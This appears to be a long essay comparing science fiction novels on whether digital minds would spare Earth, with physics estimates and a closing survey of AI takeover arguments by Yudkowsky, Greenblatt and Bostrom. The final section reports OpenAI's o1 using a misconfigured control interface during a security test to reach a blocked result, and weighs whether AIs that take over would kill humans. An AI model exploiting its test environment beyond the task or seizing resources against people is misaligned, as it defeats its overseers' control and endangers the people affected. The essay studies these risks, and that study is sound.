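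Humans get a replacement for what they are losing. In the 2070s, several hundred cities float in Saturn's upper atmosphere, each inside a bubble kilometres across, with a diamond shell below and a bag of hot hydrogen above. Newcomers get free food, housing, clothing and monster trucks. The cities grow from seeds and multiply, and should cover the planet in a couple of decades. The narrator promises nearly a hundred times Earth's surface area, which is about right, since a sphere with the diameter Stross gives for Saturn (120,500 kilometres) has about 89 times Earth's area. Gravity at the cloud tops is only a little stronger than on Earth.

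Emigrants from Earth and Jupiter built the settlement at Saturn, partly for a Worlds' Fair. It was not compensation from the Vile Offspring, who did not build it. Saturn was available to the emigrants because nobody else had a use for it, except as a store of fusion fuel for the distant future.

A floating city is also a worse home than it sounds, because it has to heat its own gas and make its own air, whereas Earth keeps people alive without anyone's help. If the city's lift cells burst, it sinks towards hydrogen at a pressure of a couple of million atmospheres. Sirhan's city is full of software faults, and intruders break into its controls twice in one chapter. Manfred's second wife, Annette, points out that nobody can run such a place without constant surveillance. By the 2080s its inhabitants depend for protection on Aineko, the superintelligent cat in charge of the city.

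Sirhan himself calls the settlement on Saturn temporary. Machines are already at work on the planet's moons, and the narrator expects them to dismantle the gas giants too, though that will take thousands of years. The eighth chapter opens with Saturn prepared for a festival that will last almost twenty Saturn years, or well over five centuries on Earth, "before the Demolition". The refugees have gained time because a bigger planet is harder to dismantle, but the reason for dismantling Earth also applies to Saturn.

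### The vote and the departure

By the 2080s the half-built Matrioshka brain is darkening Earth's skies, and the planet's plant life has crashed for lack of light. Even so, most of the people who still have bodies live on Earth, and a few million live at Saturn.

Amber runs for Saturn's assembly and calls for a state of emergency and an all-out effort to build a starship. She thinks the people there have at most a billion seconds, just under 32 years, before the Vile Offspring come for them.

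She has advantages that the messengers in *Diaspora* lacked. Her voters have decades to think, whereas the people in Atlanta had four days, and she belongs to their community. She can also send partial copies of herself to canvass the entire electorate at once, varying their outfits so that no more than a few thousand people see the same one.

But the electorate includes dead people whom the Vile Offspring have reconstructed from their writings, for reasons nobody on Saturn understands. The Vile Offspring transmit them to the refugee camps, where charities give them bodies. A newly revived Victorian, for example, lacks the knowledge to judge the threat from a swarm of nanocomputers. Annette describes the swing voters as "future-shocked, timid". Amber loses the election to the Conservationists, who want to stay at home.

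Her supporters leave anyway, with help from the uploaded lobsters that Manfred rescued in the first chapter. The lobsters now have large ships and offer to carry human uploads who agree to work as explorers and mapmakers. The route leads back to a brown dwarf about three light-years away, where Amber's first expedition found an alien communications router. A brown dwarf is a dim object too small to shine like a star. In the last chapter, set long afterwards, people are living in habitats around the brown dwarf.

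In the eighth chapter, Earth still exists, darkened and failing, but the narrator predicts its destruction. Somebody has already recorded the buildings of Brussels in minute detail and transmitted them to Saturn for rebuilding, and the narrator says the rest of the planet's surface will eventually follow. The Vile Offspring will then "core the planet like an apple" and turn it into more computers. The chapter's guide for newcomers lists Mercury, Venus, the Moon, Mars, the asteroid belt and Jupiter as places that posthumans have dismantled or are dismantling, but Earth is not yet on the list.

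Most of Earth's people probably could not have left. Anyone willing to upload could travel as data, but those who refused would have to go as Pamela did, frozen in a container. Moving a billion of them in Amber's billion seconds would mean launching one person every second.

### What anyone had promised

Stross mentions no promise about Earth. The narrator says the planet is preserved, but not who is preserving it or why. The starship's crew hears of two laws that apply throughout the solar system, and both concern the rights and duties of resurrected people.

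Call to Reason quotes the passage on Manfred's original scheme, the closest thing to a plan, which began with low-mass bodies such as the Moon and Mars. The passage sets an order of work and exempts nobody.

Low mass cannot fully explain Earth's reprieve, because Venus has about four-fifths of Earth's mass and is already being dismantled. Perhaps the billions of people living on and near Earth made dismantling it awkward. The Saturn guide says that some posthumans take an interest in their human ancestors, so sentiment may also have played a part. Either would explain a delay, but neither obliges anyone to keep sparing Earth.

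Humans might have obtained a promise to protect Earth early on. In the first chapters, people still write the laws, and uploaded minds come to Manfred for help because they have nowhere else to go. He generously uses his influence to win rights for them and asks for nothing on Earth's behalf, perhaps because it doesn't occur to him that Earth needs protecting. By the 2070s it is probably too late. The inner system holds many species, along with many companies that can appear and vanish within days, and none of them could make a promise on behalf of the rest.

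Even a signed treaty securing Earth for humans would have been worth little. The Saturn guide's list of things that are legal but stupid includes giving one's bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister, buying title to a planet, and entering into a contract with anything that runs Economics 2.0. The treaty would have involved the last two.

Bayesian Investor repeats a joke from a reading group that discussed the book: "The meat shall inherit the earth." Unenhanced humans do keep Earth for some decades, but nobody ever gave it to them.

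### A hopeful book or a grim one

Some readers have found the novel much more cheerful than this. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) presents it as the story of the human species' "transcendence", in a scenario that is essentially that of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that people will merge with their machines and be much better off. In this reading, Earth is where minds began, and their survival matters more than the planet's.

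The plot gives some support for this. The Macxes are very hard to kill, and Manfred spends about twenty years as a flock of pigeons before coming back as a young man. The refugees on Saturn have all their basic needs met. The lobsters' offer also supports Manfred's old motto, "Only the generous survive!", since he helped them when they had nothing to give him. Some humans also escape to another star.

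Marszalski takes a middle view, calling the novel a "dystopian take" on the future of economics but finding comfort in the Saturn colony, which he treats as a refuge at the end of the book. The colonists stay out of Economics 2.0 but use some of its technology, and they can still enjoy food, friendship and art for their own sake. He compares the colony to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a society with a single authority at the top.

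The plot does not support Marszalski's view of Saturn. Amber spends the eighth chapter trying to persuade people to leave it, and the last chapter is set elsewhere. A single authority over Saturn would not control the inner solar system, where the danger comes from. Marszalski is right that the people who remain human are those who refuse to compete, but refusing works only while they can still move farther out.

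Stross rejects the cheerful reading. In the 2013 crib sheet he wrote that the book only looks like the work of a techno-optimist, and that in the background "horrible things are happening". He also described Aineko as an abusive monster that uses the cat's body as a sock puppet, which makes the cat's government of Saturn much less reassuring. Although an author's comment eight years after publication doesn't settle what a novel means, details such as Pamela's speech and the failing plants on Earth support his reading.

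A reader could easily miss the loss of Earth. The story stays with one lively family that nearly always finds another way out, and most of the bad news comes in short bulletins between scenes or in a bitter old woman's complaints. The prose is also crowded with gadgets, and Call to Reason's reviewer thought it sometimes read as if Stross had begun with a list of cool things to include. The hopeful reading is fairly accurate for the people who escape, but the book gives only a few sentences to the billions who stay on Earth.

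In the crib sheet, Stross compared humanity under Economics 2.0 to the dodo, "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource". The novel had already mentioned the bird at the family reunion, where Sirhan recommends the egg mayonnaise and says it goes a long way to explain why the dodo became extinct the first time. His remark implies that someone has brought the species back and that people are eating it again.

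## Earth held by a guardian, a quarantine or a human threat

*The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, is a farce set in the first century after the singularity. Its solar system resembles the one in *Accelerando*, except that someone maintains Earth. About a billion people still live on the planet, in what the narrator calls a preserve. Software minds have taken apart the rest of the inner solar system to make computers, and their swarm, called the cloud, is thick enough to hide the sun. One beam of light gets through and follows Earth around its orbit.

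The cloud is a guardian because it lets that beam through. In *Accelerando*, Earth's plants die because nobody lets the light past. Here the cloud has to keep a moving gap open year after year for people who give it nothing in return, and if it stopped, Earth would freeze even without an attack.

It is hard to say who decided on this. The narrator mentions no treaty when he introduces the preserve. The cloud is a crowd of bickering individuals spread over quadrillions of machines, though it looks like one enormous mind from the ground. Nobody could easily have made a promise for all of them. Most have lost interest in their relatives on Earth. A few occasionally feel nostalgic and broadcast designs for inventions that can wreck whole industries and cultures, and someone on Earth always tries them.

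Citizens' juries decide which of these inventions to allow, but they have no power over the cloud. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who has ripped the electric wiring out of his house, signs up for jury service because he wants to say no to something.

### A planning hearing for the planet

Huw's mother, a prize-winning mathematician who left for the cloud decades ago, comes back in a borrowed construction machine with a summons. Huw, who is now a woman, refuses, so her mother saws open her skull and uploads her. A Planning Committee in the cloud is considering an application to digest Earth, and the defence needs witnesses. The applicants propose to upload everything with a nervous system, from humans to field mice, and run it all in a simulation. They predict that "nobody will be able to tell the difference at first", and that people will be grateful once they notice how much better off they are.

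The cloud hardly needs the room, since nearly all its capacity holds junk that its citizens can't bring themselves to delete. The argument Huw hears in court is about kindness. A glamorous copy of Huw tells the Committee that a billion people on Earth are prisoners of their own brains, and that trillions of minds in the cloud have lacked the compassion to free them. Only a guardian poses this kind of danger, because a civilization that didn't feel responsible for humans' welfare wouldn't bother to move them somewhere it thought was better.

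The cloud already has some evidence about whether they would be grateful. To prepare Huw for the witness stand, it runs many copies of her at about 17 million times normal speed, so that two years of solitary training take about four seconds. When Huw asks about the other copies, the program in charge tells her that 98 per cent have killed themselves and that most of the rest are catatonic. None of the witnesses she hears mentions this, though it may be weak evidence about anyone else, because Huw hates technology far more than most people do.

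A right to be heard is of little use to the slower party. The Committee has been sitting in private for nearly sixteen seconds when Huw arrives, and at the speed her training ran, sixteen seconds would amount to eight and a half years. A human judge misses her turn to object because her clerk misfiled the summons for three days, and the chair rules that she has lost her chance. Huw never testifies either. The Committee hears the glamorous copy under Huw's name, and when Huw shouts from the floor, nobody seems able to hear her.

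Citizens of the cloud can open the record of a private hearing if enough of them pool their computers to break its encryption. This takes a day or two with machines made from a decent-sized asteroid, and the encryption is meant to test how much the public cares. The billion people whose planet is at stake have no such machines, so the test leaves out their concern.

Huw also struggles to find anything to say. A software assistant that appears as a genie tells her that violence is useless in the cloud and that she needs a better argument. She argues first that a simulation always loses some detail of the original, and then that nothing in it is truly spontaneous. Her third argument is the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding a word. The genie answers the first argument by pointing at their surroundings, sighs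 at the second, and responds to the third with a takeaway order. He reminds her that her judges are as attached to computers as she is to rocks. Earth's people, who have never needed a reason to exist before, now need one that appeals to minds with quite different tastes.

Her opponents have cheated as well. Huw discovers that somebody has infected the glamorous copy with a malicious program that has eroded the copy's attachment to the physical world. Two religious zealots whom Huw knows from Earth then boast that they fixed the outcome. They wanted to demolish the planet because a billion newly uploaded people would give them an army. Many minds in the cloud would like Earth's six trillion trillion kilograms of matter, but the people who rigged this hearing came from Earth and had learned the guardian's procedures.

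Even so, the cloud holds a hearing, which the posthumans in *Accelerando* never do. Its rules allow appeals for procedural errors, and when Huw brings proof of the tampering, the chair admits to being disturbed. This respect for procedure may come from fear. Adrian, an acquaintance of Huw's, passes on a rumour that the world government's AIs hid "poison pills" in the cloud's hardware while the cloud was first growing, in case its owners ever wanted to shut it down. He thinks the story is nonsense, but he suspects that the cloud isn't sure enough of that to skip the legal procedures. If he is right, part of Earth's legal protection depends on a weapon that may not exist, and if it doesn't, that protection will last only until somebody in the cloud checks the hardware's design.

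A stronger alien power called the Authority then reduces Jupiter's moon Io to dust and takes over the cloud's three largest simulated worlds. It claims to be a merger of about 65,000 species that patrols the galaxy and destroys any species that tries to transcend its biology and proves unfit. The Committee appoints Huw as its ambassador and warns her that if she fails, neither the Committee nor Earth will survive. The people on Earth, who had needed protection only from the cloud, are now being judged along with it, even though they turned transcendence down.

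### A keeper who would let Earth burn

Gaia, the mind that runs Earth in Poul Anderson's *Genesis* (2000), is partly human in origin. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Laurinda Ashcroft, the human interface to a supercomputer called Terra Central, chooses to merge with it on the brink of the next ice age. Millions of years later, the computer becomes part of Gaia. Ashcroft had helped persuade humanity to accept the machine's plan for the next hundred thousand years over a human plan for the next ten thousand.

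People under Gaia are safe but have very little say. They can't make war even if they want to, as Kirkus Reviews notes in its review of *Genesis*. Damien Broderick (2000), in *Poul Anderson's "Genesis"*, cites an episode in which Gaia holds rigid, gorgeous rival clans "in check and paralysis". Peace may be hard to separate from paralysis here, because a mind that can prevent every war presumably has to watch every quarrel, and people who know this may stop trying to change anything.

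Broderick places the crisis a billion years or more from now, when the swelling Sun threatens to destroy Earth. Gaia wants to let the planet die because saving it would disturb the natural course of events. Other machine minds across the galaxy find this perverse. They have also noticed gaps in the data she sends them, and Allie explains in *GMRC Review* that these could be accidental or deliberate. Alpha, the nearest of the other minds, sends an agent called Wayfarer to investigate, along with a copy of the long-dead astronaut Christian Brannock.

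According to Kirkus Reviews (2000), Gaia has secretly been running simulations of alternative pasts and futures in which untold numbers of people suffer. She has also re-created living humans and released them on the real Earth. When Brannock learns of this, she tries to subdue him.

Gaia is like a trustee with her own idea of what a child's inheritance is for. She already runs Earth, so she has no need to steal it, which is what people usually fear from a trustee. But no promise binds her to any other idea of the planet's purpose, and the people living there cannot resist her. Only minds of her own rank can check her, and they became suspicious partly because her data had gaps. If she had hidden her deception more carefully, they might not have suspected her.

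In Gaia's favour, she and the machine that preceded her have a longer record than any other guardian in these stories. Broderick credits Ashcroft with planning Earth's first rescue from the cosmos, and Gaia later ended war. Her view of the Sun is also easier to defend than her peers suppose. Park wardens sometimes let a forest fire burn because they consider fire part of the forest. If Earth could survive the ageing Sun only through constant engineering, it would arguably no longer be the planet that anyone set out to preserve. But Gaia has put people back on Earth, so she can no longer justify leaving it to the Sun, just as a warden who had moved families into a forest couldn't justify letting it burn.

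### The last humans as a collection

In Brian Aldiss's story "Neanderthal Planet", machines look after 19,940 humans. The story is the oldest of the five works in this section. Author Wars' database entry *Neanderthal Planet* dates it to 1960, and SF Encyclopedia's *Aldiss, Brian W* lists a 1970 collection under the same title.

The humans have good reason to be grateful to the machines. According to the blog Science Fiction Though the Decades (2015), the machines saved what was left of humanity and the wildlife after a "Nuclear Week" that humans had caused. Without the machines, there might be no humans left. The machines could also reasonably doubt that people who had done this once could be trusted with weapons again.

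But the machines have kept people in custody ever since rescuing them. A doctor who saves a patient's life doesn't get to keep him in the ward for good. The machines also hold people and animals together in what amounts to a zoo, which suggests that they are preserving a species. A zoo can be judged a success if its population holds steady, whatever the animals want. Gaia at least had human ancestry and strong opinions about Earth. Aldiss's machines could keep their humans alive for centuries and meet every target they had set themselves without giving the humans any say in how they lived.

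The machines let intellectuals leave to colonize other planets, including Nehru II, where the protagonist, Anderson, is heading. Nobody has heard from the people who went there before him. The machines may believe that educated people can run their own affairs, but the policy would also remove the people best able to organize a protest from the reserve without harming anyone.

### A planet that both sides avoid

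Earth has no guardian in Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix* (1985). The human colonies in space have split into two factions, the Shapers, who use biology to remake humanity, and the Mechanists, who use machines. *You Say You Got A Real Solution* (Nicoll, 2019) describes an increasingly tense cold war between them. Members of both factions still have bodies, so neither is a digital civilization, but both have moved a long way from the unenhanced human. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, Earth expelled both factions at some point in the past, and both now regard it as interdicted, or closed to them.

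The people behind an interdict don't have to judge a guardian's character or hold a weapon, and nobody has to like them. Hatred between the factions may even help protect them. If the Shapers landed on Earth, the Mechanists would have to assume that they wanted recruits or a base, and would probably respond. Hostile armies sometimes leave a strip of land empty between them for this reason, and wildlife can thrive there.

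The interdict is weak because the factions who observe it could also break it. Earth was once strong enough to throw them out, but they have been improving themselves ever since, and it is doubtful that anyone on the planet could do it again. The Kirkus review of *Schismatrix* mentions hundreds of independent societies, republics and corporations besides the two main powers. They have to obey the interdict too, and any of them might decide that it was out of date.

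Then the Investors arrive. These huge reptilian aliens have a passion for trade and are not bound by an understanding between two human factions. They encourage business instead of war, and for a time the Shapers and Mechanists put their differences aside. Nearly everyone in space welcomes the peace, but if rivalry kept both factions away from Earth, they could now agree to develop it.

Reviewers disagree about Earth's condition in the novel. Kirkus Reviews says it was destroyed, while HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (3)* (2019) calls it ruined. The Goodreads account, in which Earth is off limits, makes more sense if people still live there, since there would be little reason to close a dead planet. HILOBROW also says that the hero, Abelard Lindsay, rebels against the Mechanists early in his career to preserve Earth-bound human culture. He does this from space and ends up exiled to a lunar colony.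 His cause could flourish in space while the people on Earth died out, and nobody would know because nobody visits them. The fleshers in *Diaspora* also suffered from a lack of contact, though they had two visitors.

### Weapons aimed at Jupiter

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), the digital minds, rather than the unenhanced humans, are confined to a reserve. Publishers Weekly's review describes them as godlike and possibly insane former humans who uploaded themselves and built a civilization on Jupiter. Most of the inner solar system belongs to the Solar Union, a socialist society of thirty billion people. Yee (2003) adds that parts of Earth still belong to "non-cos", low-tech anarchists who keep old habits such as using money.

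The Cassini Division of the title is a semi-independent military force that keeps the two populations apart. According to the 2023 review *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, it destroys every probe or remnant that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere, which confines the fast minds to the one planet they have absorbed. The humans adopted this policy because a storm of computer viruses from Jupiter once shut down nearly all the computing equipment on Earth and caused much of the chaos that followed. The Division still has to defend against such attacks.

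Humans control this threat themselves, so unlike in the other arrangements, they don't have to trust a keeper or hope that two enemies go on hating each other. They also don't have to understand the other side. HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (53)* (2020) notes that the Division can't make sense of the fast minds' goals or view of the world. Thirty billion people live in freedom behind the Division's guns, far more than the one billion under Doctorow and Stross's cloud or the 19,940 in Aldiss's zoo.

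The fast minds have not promised to stay on Jupiter. They stay because the Division destroys whatever leaves, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the Division can keep doing it. The fast minds have been evolving at great speed for untold generations, and during the novel they become conscious again. If they had, to use an invented figure, a 1 per cent chance each year of getting past the blockade, the chance of it holding for a century would be only about 37 per cent. An officer who works this out will be tempted to bomb Jupiter now, while she is sure that the bombs will work.

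The Division has reached the same conclusion and, according to HILOBROW, is planning a pre-emptive strike. This precaution could start the war that the humans fear, because minds on Jupiter could reason the same way. If they expected an attack, they would have a reason to break out early, even if they had been content where they were.

The sum also leaves out the possibility that the fast minds have become harmless or would be willing to talk. The hatred that MacLeod's narrator, the officer Ellen May Ngwethu, feels for them makes it hard for her to consider this. Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* remarks on how strongly that hatred comes across, even as MacLeod introduces reasons to question what the minds are. The Division has drawn up its plans to bomb the minds on Jupiter without knowing whether they are people, which would make the bombing mass murder, or machinery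 without consciousness, which would make it closer to demolition.

Yee reports that the humans in the novel debate whether to bomb the fast minds or try to communicate with them, and that Ellen takes the losing side, presumably the one in favour of bombing. Having a society control the threat is a real strength, because a frightened commander acting alone might already have fired, whereas the Division's members can outvote her. But a vote to talk leaves the bombs in place, and the losers can call for bombing again after the next alarm. Fantasy Literature hints that Ellen decides to attack something at the climax, but doesn't name the target.

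Destroying everything on Jupiter would not settle the matter, because more of the fast minds are in storage on New Mars, a distant colony reached through a wormhole called the Malley Mile. Someone there might start them up again, and the Division can't be sure of guarding every place where copies are kept. Part of Ellen's mission is to find the physicist Malley and persuade him to help her get through the wormhole.

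In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi describes the Solar Union as a utopia that runs on "crass self-interest" and the principle that might makes right, which its citizens call the true knowledge. Their threat is easy to believe because nobody would expect moral qualms to stop them from carrying it out. But the principle protects humans only while they are the stronger side, since it would give the fast minds every right to Earth if they ever became strong enough to take it.

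## Whether digital civilizations would want Earth's matter and sunlight

A promise, guardian or blockade that protects Earth is easier to maintain when digital minds would gain little by taking the planet. Egan and Stross disagree about how much they would gain. Egan's citizens live in polises small enough to hold in one hand and want almost nothing physical, while Stross's posthumans compete for all the matter they can turn into computers. Neither novelist calculates how much digital minds would give up by sparing Earth, but the calculation is short.

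### The price of the sunlight

Sunlight spreads out evenly in every direction. At Earth's distance, 149.6 million kilometres, it covers an enormous sphere, and Earth blocks a disc of it with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² ÷ 4πd² = 6,371² ÷ (4 × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Someone who earned $100,000 a year and gave up the same share would lose less than a hundredth of a cent.

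The calculation treats the Sun as a point, but from Earth the Sun is a disc half a degree wide, so a real gap in a swarm of solar collectors would have to be larger. A swarm halfway between Earth and the Sun would need a gap about 700,000 kilometres across for the whole disc to be visible from Earth, and that gap would let through one part in 180,000 of the Sun's light. Nearly all of that light would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it, so the final loss could still be close to one part in 2.2 billion. The gap would also have to move with Earth, as it does in *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors would regularly have to turn edge-on or time their crossings to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight.

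Waste heat is a bigger problem than shade. A swarm has to get rid of all the energy it absorbs, and *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) warns that the heat from a complete swarm would act as a greenhouse for the whole inner solar system. A thin, complete shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun would block none of Earth's light, but its inner face would shine about 340 watts of infrared onto every square metre of Earth, day and night. Earth now absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, and the extra heat would eventually boil the oceans. Builders could insulate the inner face and send the heat outwards, but they would need a reason to do so. A shell inside Earth's orbit would pass on about as much power as the Sun does now, but as infrared, which plants can't use.

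### Half the rock

Earth's matter is a much larger share of what is nearby. Earth has just over half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, which is 11.8 trillion trillion kilograms.

Taking a planet apart means lifting each piece against the gravity of the rest. For a ball of uniform density, the minimum energy is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. Real planets are denser in the middle, so they require somewhat more energy. Dividing this energy by the Sun's total output, 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, gives the time needed if all of that power went into lifting.

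| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy per kilogram (megajoules) | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.012 | 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 5.4 | 78 minutes |
| Mars | 0.107 | 7.6 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 0.815 | 32 | 4.7 days |
| Earth | 1 | 37.5 | 6.8 days |
| Saturn | 95 | 390 | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 318 | 1,090 | 171 years |

Stross is about right on Jupiter. His narrator says that even the Sun's entire output could not lift the planet's mass into orbit "in less than centuries", and the minimum is 171 years, if no energy is wasted or used for other work. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who in 1960 proposed surrounding a star with orbiting collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, estimated that taking apart and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take the Sun's total output for 800 years, according to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008).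 The narrator's claim that Saturn would last thousands of years is much less secure, because it holds only if the builders used less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output to take the planet apart.

The times in the table are not construction schedules, because builders would have to start with almost no collectors. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* discusses a published plan to take Mercury apart in about 31 years by using each new collector's energy to launch material for more. It argues that directing so much power at the planet would probably make the surface too hot for the launch equipment. If the plan worked, the swarm would grow exponentially, so the sky would look almost normal for decades before Earth lost most of its light in the last few years.

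Dismantling Earth would take as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in 41 million years, so it makes sense only for someone who wants the material. Earth also takes more energy per kilogram to dismantle than any other rocky planet, though Venus is close behind. A builder who started with the planet that took the least energy per kilogram would therefore reach Earth last among the rocky planets, even if it didn't care about the people living there.

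Counting other sources of matter makes Earth a smaller share of the total, but most of them have drawbacks. The asteroid belt is easy to mine but weighs only about 3 per cent as much as the Moon. If the gas giants count, Earth is about one part in 450 of the planets' total mass, but Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, and a kilogram of Jupiter takes about 29 times as much energy to lift as a kilogram of Earth. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 essay, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Less than 2 per cent of the Sun is heavier than helium, but even that would make about 5,500 Earths. However, lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes about 5,000 times as much energy as lifting the average kilogram of Earth. The next nearest star is 4.25 light-years away, so its matter could supply colonists who went there but would be of little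 use to anyone who needed material here soon.

Earth is most tempting to a digital civilization early on, when it is half the rock the civilization can reach. Once the civilization had spread across the galaxy, Earth would be a negligible share of its matter, though it might not survive until then.

It is also unclear how much rock a digital civilization would need. According to Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain*, Bradbury thought that the first such brain would take most of the silicon in Venus. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), however, finds that adding mass beyond a small sphere brings an extremely small return, and that nested shells add nothing for computers that work at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Less efficient computers would benefit somewhat from widely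 spaced shells. If this is right, Stross's posthumans could use nearly all the Sun's energy without taking Earth apart. They might still want the rock for memory, because a mind that never deletes anything needs ever more storage.

### One expansionist is enough

Even slow growth can lead a civilization to fill a solar system. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* summarizes Dyson's argument that growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies a civilization a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that a Dyson swarm could build up without a plan, from many independent groups that each keep wanting more energy.

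In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explains how such growth could override what most minds want. He imagines uploads who sell their work and copy themselves. One hires a specialist program to do her arithmetic. Others hire programs for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Uploads who hire such programs outcompete those who insist on doing everything themselves. In the end, Bostrom writes, "There might be no niche for mental architectures of a human kind." The economy could be enormous but contain nobody conscious enough to enjoy it.

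Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution will go this way by default. If it does, he says, the losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. An Earth reserve would be the second kind of loss. Bostrom doubts that the survivors could keep their competitors from taking their property in the long run. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

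Bostrom proposes coordinating to change incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidizing human-like minds. Banning the dangerous kinds of mind would come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. No single country could maintain such taxes and subsidies for long, because its rivals would outgrow it, so Bostrom thinks they would require a singleton, which could be a world government, a very powerful machine or a stable alliance.

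The same reasoning applies to Earth's rock. Nobody falls behind if everyone leaves it alone, because they all give up the same opportunity, but a party that takes it while the others hold back ends up with more rock than all its rivals put together.

Bostrom published his paper a year before *Accelerando* came out as a book, and the novel closely matches his argument. Economics 2.0 rewards minds that give up what makes them human, and nobody has the authority to tax or restrain them. The argument also requires scarcity, which exists in the novel because its posthumans can always use more hardware. If their computers needed as little matter as the thermodynamic work suggests, competition might still ruin human workers but leave the planet intact.

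*Diaspora* is the harder case, because the polises have no obvious singleton either. A ten-centimetre polis might weigh about a kilogram, and it would have to double about 82 times to outweigh Earth. The polises' clock started 910 years before the story opens, so a polis that doubled every eleven years would have outweighed Earth by then. At Dyson's 1 per cent a year, it would have reached only about eight and a half tonnes. Citizens can therefore have wants without ending the peace in *Diaspora*, but every polis has to keep its growth well below 6 per cent a year for nine centuries.

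Egan gives the polises a motive to police one another, their contempt for mindless expansion, but he doesn't show them doing it. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be as abstract as a widely shared moral code, if the code included some means of enforcing itself. The citizens share a code, but Egan shows no means of enforcing it. They can also rewrite their own values, as Inoshiro does, and another citizen could presumably install a permanent desire to own the physical world. The gleisners in the asteroid belt might notice if that citizen started digging, but it would think much faster than they do.

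In *Diaspora*, Egan has a partial defence against Bostrom's argument. Competition spreads only if those who fall behind have to respond, and a polis that needs a kilogram of hardware loses nothing when its neighbour acquires a mountain, so it has no reason to join a race. But one expansionist polis could still take Earth while the others stayed small and contented.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

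Some people expect superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed this in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send that amount to a stranger who asks for it, but he won't. Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system likewise makes it easy for superintelligences to spare Earth but gives them no reason to do so.

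Humans might hope to trade for the sunlight. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that it doesn't make trade more profitable than theft. Horses were worth feeding until cars arrived, and then many owners found that a horse's work was worth less than its feed. Humans would have to do something with Earth's sunlight that a superintelligence valued more than anything it could do with the light.

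Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. He thinks companies will build one, because a company whose AI settled for one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. His example of AI persistence is OpenAI's o1. During a security test, the program that o1 had to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the program, which printed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but not much evidence about whether such a system would want ever more energy after finishing. Yudkowsky replies that even a lazy mind might build a tireless servant, and that a mind with many desires would keep wanting energy if more of it always helped satisfy just one of them.

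Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agrees that completely indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone, but in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) he disputes that they would be completely indifferent. He estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very slight concern for humans could be enough. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least that much motivation and about 20 per cent likely that it would still fail to save people, which gives it a roughly 70 per cent chance of working.

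AIs could have reasons other than kindness to spare humans. Greenblatt suggests that aliens might reward the AIs for keeping humans alive, or that an AI might worry that it was living in a simulation whose owners cared how it treated people. Such caution can make sense even if the risk is very small. If an AI saw one chance in a million that killing humans would make it lose 1 per cent of everything it had, the expected loss would be one part in a hundred million. That is ten times what it would give up if sparing them took one part in a billion. But an AI could also imagine simulators who rewarded the opposite behaviour, and Greenblatt says it is unclear how this would work out.

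One reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes put the chance of an AI having even slight concern for humans at 10 to 15 per cent at most. He argued that training would have to go very well to make an AI care about real humans, in which case there would probably be no takeover. He also argued that aliens would have to want these particular humans, when the same resources might create a trillion happy beings elsewhere.

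An AI might also care slightly about Earth yet refuse to give up even a small share of its resources for it. A billionth of the stars in a galaxy of a hundred billion is a hundred stars. A man may pay five dollars to save an old tree but refuse to pay a million, however rich he becomes. An AI with that sort of concern would choose the hundred stars over Earth. Greenblatt's argument works only if the AI will give up a tiny fraction of whatever it has, regardless of how useful that fraction is.

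Even then, the AI might save the people without saving Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that all living human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, or about five millionths of the sunlight falling on Earth, before any losses in growing food. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It could also upload them, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. He estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth, but that is still the most of the three options, so an AI trying to keep people alive with the fewest resources wouldn't choose it.

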